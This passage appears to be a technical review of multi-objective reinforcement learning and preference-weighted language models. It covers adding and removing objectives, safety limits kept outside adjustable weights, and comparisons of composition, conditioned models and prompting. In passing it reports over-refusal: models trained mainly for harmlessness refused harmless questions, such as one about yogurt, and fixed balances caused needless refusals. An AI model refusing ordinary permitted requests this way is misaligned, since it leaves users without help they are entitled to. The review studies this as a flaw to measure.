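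*Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) studies agents whose objectives appear and disappear during training. An objective disappears when its reward is no longer available, even though the agent must still pursue it. For example, the sensor that measures lane position may fail while the car still has to stay in its lane. The paper's method, CORe3, adds a new output to the agent's network for each new objective. It also learns a model of every reward and uses the predictions to keep training the agent on objectives that have disappeared. If the predictions are never wrong by more than δ, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in weighted reward, or 200δ when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

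CORe3 beat the best alternative by 171% on hypervolume across four benchmarks, though on one the scores were close, at 1.06 and 1.04. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, treats new and lost objectives as a separate problem from changing weights and discusses CORe3 as a direct study of that problem. CORe3 needs further training after each change, so it isn't evidence that composition works. But it illustrates a problem that composition avoids, which is that training one network on new objectives can make it forget old ones. With composition, adding a separate model for comfort leaves the speed model unchanged.

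### Removing an objective

Suppose the passenger's employer now pays for the electricity. Setting the weight on energy to zero and rescaling the others to sum to one raises the weight on speed from 0.45 to 0.64 and the weight on comfort from 0.25 to 0.36. Deleting the energy model produces the same driving, because a model raised to the power zero has no effect on the product. Deletion also saves memory and computation, and it stops an automatic estimator such as PREFER, which keeps every weight above a small minimum, from bringing the objective back. Keeping a stored copy of the model makes it easy to restore if the employer changes its policy.

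A weight-conditioned model, such as the one from Lee and colleagues, has no component to delete. A user can set an objective's weight to zero in the prompt, but the model's parameters still reflect its training on that objective.

Subtracting an objective gives it a negative weight, which rewards the opposite behaviour. If a passenger has only stopped caring about saving electricity, the weight should be zero. For example, suppose two routes differ only by three points of energy saving. With β = 1 and a neutral reference model, a car with zero weight on energy picks each route half the time. At a weight of −0.2, it picks the wasteful one 65% of the time.

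Subtraction can also remove more than developers intend. *Geometry of Values* (2026) reports that researchers tried to reverse a model's preference between two values by subtracting everything it had learned in preference training, but the resulting model produced unusable output. The training had apparently taught the model to follow the required answer format as well as to prefer one value, and subtraction reversed both, so the researchers went on to separate the two parts. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues similarly found that learning to be unhelpful or harmful is not the exact reverse of learning to be helpful or harmless. The cosine similarity between the opposing parameter changes ranged from −0.47 to −0.71, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1.

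Setting a component's weight to zero or deleting it is cleaner, but this only returns the agent to what it would be without that component. In *LARA* (2026), small modules add corrections to a frozen model's internal signals. Setting a module's strength to zero recovers the frozen model exactly, including any tendency it already had towards the same objective. The medical model that Shahriar and colleagues adjusted gave expert answers 90% of the time without any adjustment, so removing the adjustment for expertise would not have stopped it from giving expert answers.

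The car can inherit energy saving in the same way. Suppose the recordings came from drivers who saved energy, so the reference model drives gently on 80% of trips. With β = 4 and all the weight on speed, the car drives fast on only 53% of trips, compared with 82% if the reference model were neutral.

Other objectives can also preserve some of a deleted objective's effect. Raters who judge helpfulness may mark down a dangerous answer, so the helpfulness data teach some harmlessness. In experiments by Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, the vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40. Deleting the psychological support vector from their three-vector model lowered its support score from 6.49 to −1.92, still well above the starting model's −4.57, because the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors also improved support. In the car, a comfort model would still favour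 gentle driving after the energy model was removed.

Whether this remaining influence matters depends on why the objective was removed. A passenger who no longer pays for electricity loses little if a comfortable trip also saves some. But if a company discovers that an objective such as viewing time has harmed its users, it would have to delete that component, look for the same influence in the reference model and the other objectives, and retrain any model whose data rewarded viewing time.

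### What an adequate test would measure

A convincing test would start with a working two-objective agent, freeze its components, and then add an unplanned third objective, followed by an unplanned fourth. The additions should include one that overlaps with an existing objective, one that conflicts with an existing objective, and one that requires behaviour that is rare in the recordings. Repeating the test with the additions in a different order would show whether the results depend on the order, and doing several training runs for each order would show how much they vary by chance.

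After each addition, the researchers would compare the combined agent with one trained directly on the same weighted reward, using many weights. They would also check the old trade-offs. Li, Chen and colleagues provide a good model for this, evaluating the agent on every objective it has encountered so far and measuring how much later learning harms earlier performance. Hypervolume alone would not work, because it is an area with two objectives and a volume with three, so the values before and after an addition aren't comparable. The old objectives need their own scores, at weights that keep their original proportions.

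After an objective is removed, restoring the earlier weights should restore the earlier behaviour. This is easy to check, but it only tests the arithmetic. A stricter test would compare the agent with one whose reference model and other components came from data that the removed objective had not influenced. Any difference in how often the two agents choose each kind of behaviour would measure the objective's remaining influence. The test should also record training time, memory and delay at each stage, because composition loses much of its practical advantage if adding an objective takes more resources than retraining a weight-conditioned model.

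## Keeping safety limits out of the adjustable weights

A user who doesn't pay for the electricity can drop the energy-saving objective by setting its weight to zero. If harmlessness is also an adjustable objective, the user can drop it just as easily. Some combination rules, including the one by Shi and colleagues, also accept negative weights, which can reverse a safety objective instead of only switching it off.

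A safety weight can also shrink unintentionally. If developers add four objectives one at a time, each with a weight of 0.25, and rescale the other weights each time, a safety weight of 0.9 falls to 0.28.

### Trade-offs and constraints

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that many of the things people want from an agent can be traded off against one another, but some requirements should hold whatever the user prefers. Multi-objective reinforcement learning has tools for handling the trade-offs, and safe reinforcement learning has tools for enforcing the limits. The paper concludes that, to avoid retraining, training should produce reusable components for both purposes, and the trade-offs should be controlled at inference time.

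A small example shows why a large weight is not a limit. Suppose the car has three possible plans, and any safety score of 5 or more is acceptable.

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 9 |
| Brisk | 6 | 6 |
| Reckless | 20 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on speed, the plans score 7.6, 6.0 and 4.8, so the car drives cautiously. If a long queue then raises the reckless plan's speed score to 40, its weighted reward rises to 8.8 and the car takes it, although the weights haven't changed. With 0.95 on safety, the car would do the same once the reckless plan's speed score passed 154. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general flaw of weighted sums, which allow safety and legality to be traded for helpfulness.

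If developers capped the speed score at 20, a safety weight of 0.8 would always rank the reckless plan last. But with β = 1 and a neutral reference model, the car would still drive recklessly on 5% of ordinary trips, because the product rule never gives zero probability to a plan that the reference model might produce.

### A minimum weight

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the total weight for safety and let the user divide the rest. This stops anyone from switching safety off, but the right minimum is hard to find. With a minimum of 0.5, the reckless plan wins even on an ordinary day, scoring 10.5 points against 6 and 5.5 for the other two. With a minimum of 0.7, the car always drives cautiously. The brisk plan doesn't win under any weighting, although it is acceptably safe and much faster than the cautious one.

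*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in training robots, where a small safety penalty permits violations and a large one makes the robot too timid. Rescaling rewards can also undo a minimum safety weight. If engineers multiply all the speed scores by ten, a minimum of 0.5 protects no better than one of 0.09 did before.

### A hard filter

A filter discards unacceptable options before the weights apply. In the example, it removes the reckless plan no matter how much time that plan would save. A passenger with a speed weight of 0.8 then gets the brisk plan, and one with a speed weight of 0.2 gets the cautious plan. Safety can also keep an adjustable weight, for people who want more than the minimum. Bao and colleagues recommend applying hard limits on safety, legality and privacy before any optimisation.

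A language model can write several complete answers, discard those with a predicted harm above the limit, and choose among the rest by the user's weights. This filter works only if the predictions are accurate. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) scored answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. They use this to argue that an answer only needs to pass a threshold, but it also means that nearly one in ten of the answers that pass could be harmful.

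*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a softer version, which subtracts a penalty from an answer's reward in proportion to how far its harm exceeds the limit. An answer gets no extra reward for being safer than required. When choosing among ten candidates, this method produced safe answers over 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the earlier Safe RLHF. But the penalty rate is fixed, so a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty.

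Filters for robots also have to look ahead, because a robot can be outside a forbidden area but moving too fast to avoid entering it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues train one network to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then behaves as safely as it can. A second network changes each proposed action just enough to bring the predicted harm below the limit. If no action can do that, the second network shifts the proposed action towards the least harmful one.

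With the filter, a simulated humanoid robot walking near protected areas stayed out of them in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of its reward, compared with 80.4% of runs without the filter. When the researchers also pushed the robot, the filter raised the figure from 21.5% to 85.5%, partly because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area.

Adding a filter to policies trained without one can lower their performance. In a simulated driving task, the average reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when the policy wasn't trained through the filter. Developers of a composed agent could reduce this drop by training every single-objective policy through the same filter.

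The filter still relies on weights, because its training balances keeping corrections small against a penalty for harm. In a simple braking task, halving or doubling the maximum penalty had little effect, but cutting it to a quarter lowered the safety rate from 100% to almost zero. The advantage is that developers set and test this penalty before anyone uses the system. Zhang, Singh and colleagues state that the filter still has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

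TORA's safety tests relied on weights, whereas a filter would check each plan. Diffusion planners can apply a limit during or after denoising, and *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* (2025) lists the drawbacks of the usual methods. Correcting a finished plan can produce actions unlike any in the training data. Steering the denoising with a penalty does not guarantee that the plan will meet the limit. Forcing drafts into the permitted region during denoising can be slow, and it works only if the region has no holes or dents, which excludes a road with an obstacle in the middle.

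*DiRecT* (2026) adds that making noisy drafts obey the limit can spoil the final plan, so its method steers towards a finished plan that satisfies the limit. *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (2026) handles limits that appear after training, such as a new obstacle, by changing the distribution of the planner's random starting inputs without changing the planner itself.

### A constraint with a multiplier

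Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward whose average cost stays below a limit. During training, the policy maximises

reward − λ × cost,

and the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. So λ works like a safety weight, but the limit determines its value.

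The limit is weak because it applies to an average. On the day of the long queue, the car could reach an average safety score of 5 by driving recklessly on half its trips and cautiously on the other half. Without a KL penalty, this is the fastest policy the constraint allows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint, and adds a statistical guarantee.

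The multiplier λ can be set without training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model frozen. They sample answers to a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost each value of λ would produce. The cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest value that meets the limit. For each new prompt, the system then writes several answers and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting λ times its cost.

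For a 3-billion-parameter model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values violated the safety limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF achieved a better balance between helpfulness and safety, but it requires retraining the model. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini itself, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for specialised scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the safety gain still comes only from the scoring models.

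A value of the multiplier λ that suits one set of user weights can be wrong for another. Suppose a risky manoeuvre earns 5 points for speed and causes one unit of harm, the reference model performs it on half of all trips, and β = 1. Limiting it to one trip in ten requires a λ of 3.2 for a passenger with a speed weight of 0.2, and 6.2 for one with a speed weight of 0.8. If the first passenger is in a hurry and their speed weight rises to 0.8, but λ stays at 3.2, the car performs the manoeuvre on 69% of trips. The system therefore has to recalculate λ whenever the weights change.

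Chehade and colleagues recalculate the multipliers at every token, using an approximation fast enough for this. Their method's answers won or tied on helpfulness 22.3% more often than MOD's, as judged by GPT-4, while meeting a threshold for harmlessness. The constraint is still an average over possible next tokens and relies on estimates of how the unfinished answer will turn out.

### Worst-case decoding

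Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, take the weights away from the user altogether. Their method, RMOD, looks for the policy p that does best under the least favourable weights:

max over p, min over w of λ · (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …) − KL(p ‖ q).

Each V is the predicted final reward for one objective. Here λ sets how strongly the rewards count against the KL penalty.

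RMOD generates text in blocks, usually of 16 tokens. For each block, the reference model produces 16 candidates, and a value model for each objective scores them. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the objectives and repeatedly shifts weight towards those that are doing worst. It then adds the candidate with the highest weighted score to the answer.

On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, Son and colleagues took the lower of each answer's two scores and compared it with the reference model's. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD beat the reference model 59.1% of the time and equal weights beat it 57.6% of the time. With about 1,000 prompts, chance could explain a gap that small. The gains were larger when measured by the reward models that guided the method. In a test with five objectives, safety scored lowest, and RMOD improved it while equal weights traded it for gains on the other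 objectives.

Finding the weights added less than 5% to the time, but generating and scoring 16 candidates made RMOD about ten times slower than an ordinary model. A model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers ran at ordinary speed and won 57.9% of the time.

RMOD has no fixed safety threshold, and it protects safety only when safety is the lowest-scoring objective. Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, another scores 3 and 4, and the lowest acceptable harmlessness score is 5. Helpfulness is the lower score in both answers, so the worst-case weighting counts only helpfulness, and RMOD picks the second answer even though its harmlessness score is below the minimum.

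### Who should control which weights

Published rules for model behaviour already divide control between the developer who trains a model, the operator who builds a product with it, and the user. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above operators' instructions and operators' instructions above users'. Some of its rules are defaults that users can change, and others are fixed. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets operators adjust behaviour within Anthropic's limits and users adjust it within the operator's. It also lists a few hard constraints that no instruction can lift. In a composed agent, the developer could likewise fix the constraints, the operator could set a range for each weight, and the user could choose within that range.

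There is a good case for making those ranges wide. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that the developer chooses the average preference that ordinary training builds in. *Controllable Safety Alignment* argues that safety requirements themselves depend on context. Bao and colleagues give the example of a security expert who needs code for analysing vulnerabilities. They say a single balance of helpfulness and safety often leads to needless refusal or unsafe help in such cases. They also warn that the organisations with the most computing power and data have too much influence over whose preferences count.

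Developers can also be wrong for a long time. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that researchers had built AI in 1956 and aligned it to the values of their day. If people still relied on that system, it would hold back moral change.

One argument against giving users wide control is that their weights describe only their own preferences. A passenger who accepts more danger in return for speed also exposes nearby cyclists to it. The system may also be unable to check a user's claim to be a security expert, and an agent that can influence preferences could lead its user to loosen a limit. If weights are estimated automatically, a few low ratings from an irritated user might lower a safety weight without anyone deciding to lower it.

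These arguments support giving users wide control over effects that fall mainly on themselves, such as comfort, tone or answer length, but not over limits that protect other people. Exceptions for professionals could depend on an operator verifying who they are. Tsoi and Dönmez's test for which objectives need their own weight can't determine which ones users should control, because it measures how often objectives conflict. For example, a passenger shouldn't be able to trade safety for speed, even if the two conflict on every trip.

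It is still unclear who should represent the cyclist. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as all groups whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects, along with those who have relevant authority or responsibility. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that combining many people's preferences democratically runs into impossibility results, and that letting each stakeholder set their own target avoids the problem. That solution doesn't work for a passenger and a cyclist on the same road, because the car can follow only one driving plan.

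Freedman proposes a jury of reward models. The system learns a few basic reward functions from many people's choices and represents each person by a set of weights on those functions. At inference, a language model proposes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers periodically ask new people a few questions and fit only their weights. If jurors stay for ω rounds and the population's values move by at most δ per round, old jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error.

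Freedman demonstrated this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral values she set by hand. Juries of 30 voted on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules produced the same usual winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules produced the same usual winner for only one of the three questions. The experiment shows how the system works, but not whether it would represent real people well.

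It also shows how much power the organiser has. Freedman lists the jury's membership, the candidate answers and the voting rule as settings that operators can adjust. These settings are at least visible, so outsiders could audit them. But even a representative jury can outvote the people at risk. If 25 of 30 jurors are drivers and five are cyclists, the reckless plan could win a fair vote. The jury should therefore choose only among plans that have already passed the safety limit.

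## Testing composition against conditioned models and prompting

After a safety filter removes unacceptable plans, the agent must choose among the rest according to the person's weights. It can do this through composition, a weight-conditioned model, or an ordinary prompt. Composition requires extra models, so it is worth using only if it follows the weights better than the alternatives, costs less, or handles changes that they can't.

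### What a fair test holds equal

Each method should start from the same base model and use the same training data, reward models and total training time. With three objectives, MOD runs three models for every token, while a weight-conditioned model runs one. A fair test would let the conditioned model use as much computation as MOD, for instance by writing three answers and keeping the best one under the user's weights.

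Giving every method the same β does not make the comparison quite fair. Lee and colleagues point out that when a conditioned model is trained on two objectives, each has an average weight of one half, whereas a single-objective model is trained on its objective at full weight. If the conditioned model's output did not depend on the weights in its prompt, the same β would constrain it twice as strongly. Dividing β by the number of objectives corrects for this. Doing so improved their results, although those runs also allowed the model to move further from the reference model in total.

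The final scores should come from reward models that were not used in training. On one widely used set of conversations, Lee and colleagues found that models asked mainly for harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a different one penalised them. The flaw affected every method they compared.

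A test also needs objectives that conflict, because otherwise no method can show much control over the trade-off between them. When Lee and colleagues paired faithfulness with one measure of summary quality, even separate models trained for each weighting scored almost the same.

Changing the weights can also damage abilities that none of the objectives measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a test suite that scores language quality, general ability and safety alongside the intended change. The suite compares each steered model with the original on the same prompts.

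### What hypervolume leaves out

Suppose a faulty car gives the fast style to relaxed passengers and the gentle style to hurried ones. It still offers both styles, so its hypervolume is 36, the same as a working car's. But if hurried passengers give speed a weight of 0.8 and relaxed ones give it 0.2, the faulty car's average weighted reward is 3.7, compared with 7.3 for the working car. A test therefore has to score each response under the weights the user requested.

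The average can still be high when the system serves some users badly. Lee and colleagues report the lowest weighted reward across all the weightings they tested, and the gap between the highest and the lowest. They warn that a model that ignores its user's preferences can also have a small gap. For example, a car that always drives in the middling style scores 5 under any weights, so its gap is zero. A car that picks the better of the fast and gentle styles scores between 5.5 and 9, which is better for every user, but its gap is 3.5.

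The lowest reward can also be misleading. The better car scores its lowest, 5.5, at equal weights, where none of the three styles could score higher. It is more informative to measure how far the car's reward falls below that of a model trained directly for the same weighting, but this requires training a model for each weighting tested.

### Planners conditioned on the weights

*MODULI* trains one diffusion planner on recordings labelled with the weights that produced them. The planner also receives a target return for each objective. At inference, it generates a sequence of states for the requested weights, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, as in TORA.

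MODULI sets target returns by comparing each recording with others made under similar weights, so a top target means the best result that is realistic for that preference. Asking for the best recorded return on every objective fails because no plan can achieve them all. The car can't earn 9 for speed and 8 for energy saving on the same trip. On expert recordings of a simulated walker, MODULI's method raised the hypervolume from 2.70 million to 5.20 million.

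A second network, called a slider, helps MODULI handle weightings that are missing from the data. It learns how the planner's noise predictions change as the weights change. For a missing weighting, MODULI takes the planner's noise prediction for the nearest weighting in the data and adds the slider's output, multiplied by the difference in weights.

To test this, the researchers removed the recordings at both extremes of the preference range. Hypervolume was 0.5% to 2.4% lower than when training on all the expert recordings on five two-objective tasks, and 5.6% lower on one three-objective task. Returns for the missing weightings were usually closer to their predicted maximum than those of earlier conditioned methods. The two-objective hopper was an exception, where a simpler method came closer.

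The TORA paper suggests that MODULI did better than TORA on the ant task because it had seen similar weights in training. But MODULI lost only about 0.5% of its hypervolume on that task when the extreme weights were missing from training, so familiarity may explain little of its lead. TORA's clearer advantage is that its recordings don't need weight labels.

### Language models conditioned on the weights

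Two methods from 2024 give a language model a user's preference weights in different ways. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) labels each training response with its reward scores and fine-tunes the model to write responses that match the scores in its prompt. The system must then convert the user's weights into target scores, so it needs to know the range of each reward. Panacea puts the weights inside the model's low-rank adapters, where they scale parts of the adapters' effect. It trains on weightings drawn at random from a distribution that developers fix in advance.

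Lee and colleagues designed MAESTRO, which appeared in October 2026, to choose its training weightings as it learns. A fixed choice can neglect a minority. Suppose a change to the model gains one point on 90% of the weightings in training and loses one point on the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training accepts the change. MAESTRO instead looks for

max over models, min over distributions D of E[ w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … ],

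where D determines how often each weighting appears in training and E averages over the weightings and the model's responses.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model answers eight prompts, each with weights drawn from the current distribution.
2. The system makes weightings with low scores more common. It compares each reward with the others in the same batch, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
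3. The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates it on the weighted reward.

MAESTRO uses a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over lists of numbers that sum to one, with limits that stop it from concentrating on a single weighting. MAESTRO can still focus on the wrong weightings, because a low score may mean that the objectives conflict sharply there and the model has little left to learn. In the car example, it would favour equal weights, where the better car is already doing as well as possible.

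The trained model's answers reflect the weights placed on helpfulness and harmlessness. Asked which animals a person could hunt for fun, it gave a list when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

The table gives the main results for helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over five training runs per method. All methods used LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters.

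| Method | Training, GPU hours | Hypervolume | Average reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 101.94 | – | – | – |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO also led on helpfulness and humour, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for Bone Soups. On summaries, the two were nearly tied on hypervolume, at 1.48 and 1.47, but Bone Soups scored higher on both average reward and lowest reward. When Lee and colleagues rescored the helpfulness and harmlessness responses with new reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead and RiC's results fell sharply.

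In the plots, MAESTRO matched or beat the models trained separately for each weighting. A shared model can't beat separate models that have reached their optimum, so the separate models had probably not finished improving.

The comparison with composition omits MOD, which had beaten Rewarded Soups in earlier tests. Lee and colleagues also left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step, because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. This avoids an unfair advantage but may make Bone Soups look weaker than it could be. MAESTRO did better than Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested, so learning rates don't explain the result. However, the base model is several years old, and newer models may start out much better at following weights in a prompt.

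### What remains of the cost argument

Training separate models for 11 weightings took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours each. Rewarded Soups needs two such runs, while MAESTRO's training time is close to that of one. Composition therefore takes much less training time than a separate model for every weighting, but a conditioned model can take even less.

Adding objectives later doesn't reverse this. Suppose developers start with two objectives, then add a third and a fourth one at a time, and each training run takes about nine hours. Composition needs four runs, or about 37 hours. A conditioned model trained on the first two objectives and retrained from scratch after each addition needs three runs, or about 27 hours. Composition would regain the advantage if conditioned training took much longer with more objectives, but these figures don't measure that.

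Training times also vary greatly between implementations. Luo and colleagues report that RiC took less than 3% of MOD's training time, but in Lee and colleagues' tests it took slightly longer than training the two models for Rewarded Soups. Developers should measure training time on their own system.

A new objective may not always require another training run. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, then prompted a model trained on humour and helpfulness for harmlessness and helpfulness. The trained models covered most of a range of trade-offs, a span four to five times as wide as the base model covered with the same prompts. The prompts described each objective in words as well as giving its weight, which may have helped. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new each time, and the experiment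 doesn't show that a model could follow weights on two unfamiliar objectives.

Composition keeps several advantages that don't depend on training time. Developers can reuse single-objective models they already have, and they don't need all the data and reward functions in one place. If an old reward function is no longer available, they can still combine the model trained on it with a new model, but they can't retrain a conditioned model on both objectives in the usual way.

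Retraining a conditioned model can change its behaviour even when the new objective has zero weight. With composition, setting the new objective's weight to zero and restoring the old weights brings back the earlier agent exactly. A company that has spent months testing that agent may value being able to recover it more than nine hours of computing.

### Prompting as a rival

Luo and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with MATO, which treats each preference separately. They used 945 questions, each with four equally weighted preferences. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the table shows how often an answer earned at least 3 out of 5 on all four preferences.

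| Model | No preferences given | Prompting | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 78% | 88% | 90% |

MATO beat prompting on every model. Its lead was 8 percentage points on the smallest model, 5 on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Qwen3-32B, so it didn't shrink steadily as the models grew.

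OPAD, which puts all the preferences in one prompt and strengthens the prompt's effect on each word, achieved 10 of the 12 points, so most of that last gain didn't come from treating the preferences separately. Across the five models, MATO led OPAD by 1 to 5 points, and chance could explain the smallest differences.

The results also depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers from the four smaller models, success rates were much lower and MATO led prompting by at most 4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods satisfied all four preferences 42% of the time.

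MATO's advantage over prompting was clearer with many preferences. With two per question, MATO averaged 4.33 out of 5 and prompting averaged 4.31. With six, the averages were 3.88 and 3.51. Luo and colleagues say that prompting may be preferable for two to four preferences when speed matters. Prompting took 0.06 seconds per token throughout, at most half of MATO's time even when MATO ran its prompts in parallel.

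Using the same base model is right for studying a method, but someone choosing a system can also change the model. Prompting Qwen3-32B satisfied all four preferences more often than MATO on Qwen3-8B (78% against 75%) but had a slightly lower average score (4.24 against 4.30). Prompting the larger model was therefore competitive. It needed more memory but was probably cheaper to run, because one pass through 32 billion parameters takes less computation than MATO's six passes through 8 billion.

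Prompting was worse than the other methods at following numerical weights. Luo and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. Prompted models scored well on both, but their results were unevenly spread, so changing the weights didn't reliably change the answers to match. MOD, RiC and separately trained models moved more smoothly between the objectives, although their overall scores were generally lower and they were more prone to exploit flaws in the reward models. MATO combined high scores with better control than prompting.

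### Whether stronger models still need help

Prompting sometimes fails mainly because the model doesn't recall the user's preference. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on preferences stated earlier in a conversation. The model scored 67.0 when the question came directly after the preference, but 13.3 when five unrelated turns separated them.

The method uses more computation to choose an answer. It compares each candidate's probability with and without the stated preference, and favours candidates that the preference makes much more likely. Choosing from 16 answers raised the score from 67.0 to 74.1, and a search that compared partial answers raised it to 77.7. After five unrelated turns, the search scored only 33.4. An application can avoid much of this drop by storing the current preference and repeating it with every new question.

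Stronger models don't always share these weaknesses. *When Context Changes* (2026) placed a reminder of a user's old preference in the conversation and labelled it as out of date. Qwen2.5-7B still answered with the old preference 14.8% of the time, and 36.7% of the time when the reminder was moved closer to the question. GPT-4o never did so with the reminder in either position.

Some newer models still struggle with long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models followed style and format instructions over 50 turns. Ten were open-weight, and the best performer was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. When a user replaced an instruction, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell faster than before. Models had more difficulty when the user added instructions and kept the old ones. Their accuracy at following all of them at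 once fell by 63% on average over the conversation, and by 40% for Gemini. This suggests that an application should rewrite its full list of current preferences after each change instead of letting instructions accumulate.

Models have more trouble when nobody states the change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 frontier models on six months of simulated conversation, in which a user might mention becoming a chief executive without saying that they now preferred direct advice to philosophical discussion. The models then chose among five replies, and all 25 leaned towards the outdated preference when they made mistakes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. The researchers had made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

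Two of the newest models became 11 to 22 percentage points more accurate when given one added sentence stating the change in the user's preferences. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the user now wanted. Composition would not solve that problem, because someone would still have to supply the weights.

An agent that inferred a preference change from every life event would also make mistakes. In the same project, 160 people rated their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in several related preferences. Asking the person is safer than assuming that an event such as a new job has changed what they want.

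Agents that use tools can also adapt how they work with a person. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different preferences, such as how often they wanted to confirm an action, and used other language models to rate the interactions. Agents that adapted to these preferences scored 3.6% to 11.6% higher than the same models without adaptation, with a gain of 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Jiang and colleagues also found strong potential in letting people steer a social media feed with plain requests, such as asking it to stop showing a topic. They warn, however, that agents can use personal information too often or where it is irrelevant, and that adding a memory system reduces this problem in some models and worsens it in others.

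These tests support prompting when a request can be stated clearly in words, especially with a strong model and an up-to-date list of preferences. They don't measure whether a frontier model can distinguish a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7, or move evenly between objectives as the weights change. Luo and colleagues tested numerical control on an 8-billion-parameter model, so their result doesn't show whether composition keeps its advantage in much stronger models. A developer could test this by giving a frontier model the same questions at 11 weightings and checking whether independently scored answers change in the requested proportions.

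### Choosing an approach

The table pairs each common change with the approach that seems most sensible to try first. It assumes that any safety limits stay outside the adjustable weights.

| Change | Approach to try first | When to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a clear request in words | Prompt a strong model and repeat the current preferences beside each question | Use trained controls if the request requires precise numerical trade-offs |
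| The weights on known objectives change often | A weight-conditioned model | Use composition if good single-objective models already exist |
| A robot's user changes the balance between speed and energy use | A conditioned planner, if the recordings have weight labels | Combine separate planners if they don't |
| A user adds an objective that words can describe | Add it to the prompt | Try MATO for six or more preferences on an open model |
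| A new objective needs training | Compare retraining a conditioned model with adding one component | Prefer composition if old data are missing or the earlier agent must remain recoverable |
| An objective is no longer wanted | Set its weight to zero, or delete its component | Retrain if its influence on other components is harmful |
| A preference may have changed without the user saying so | Ask the user | Estimate the weights if repeated questions would be a burden |
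| The system offers only finished text | Prompting | Switch to an open model if numerical control is essential |
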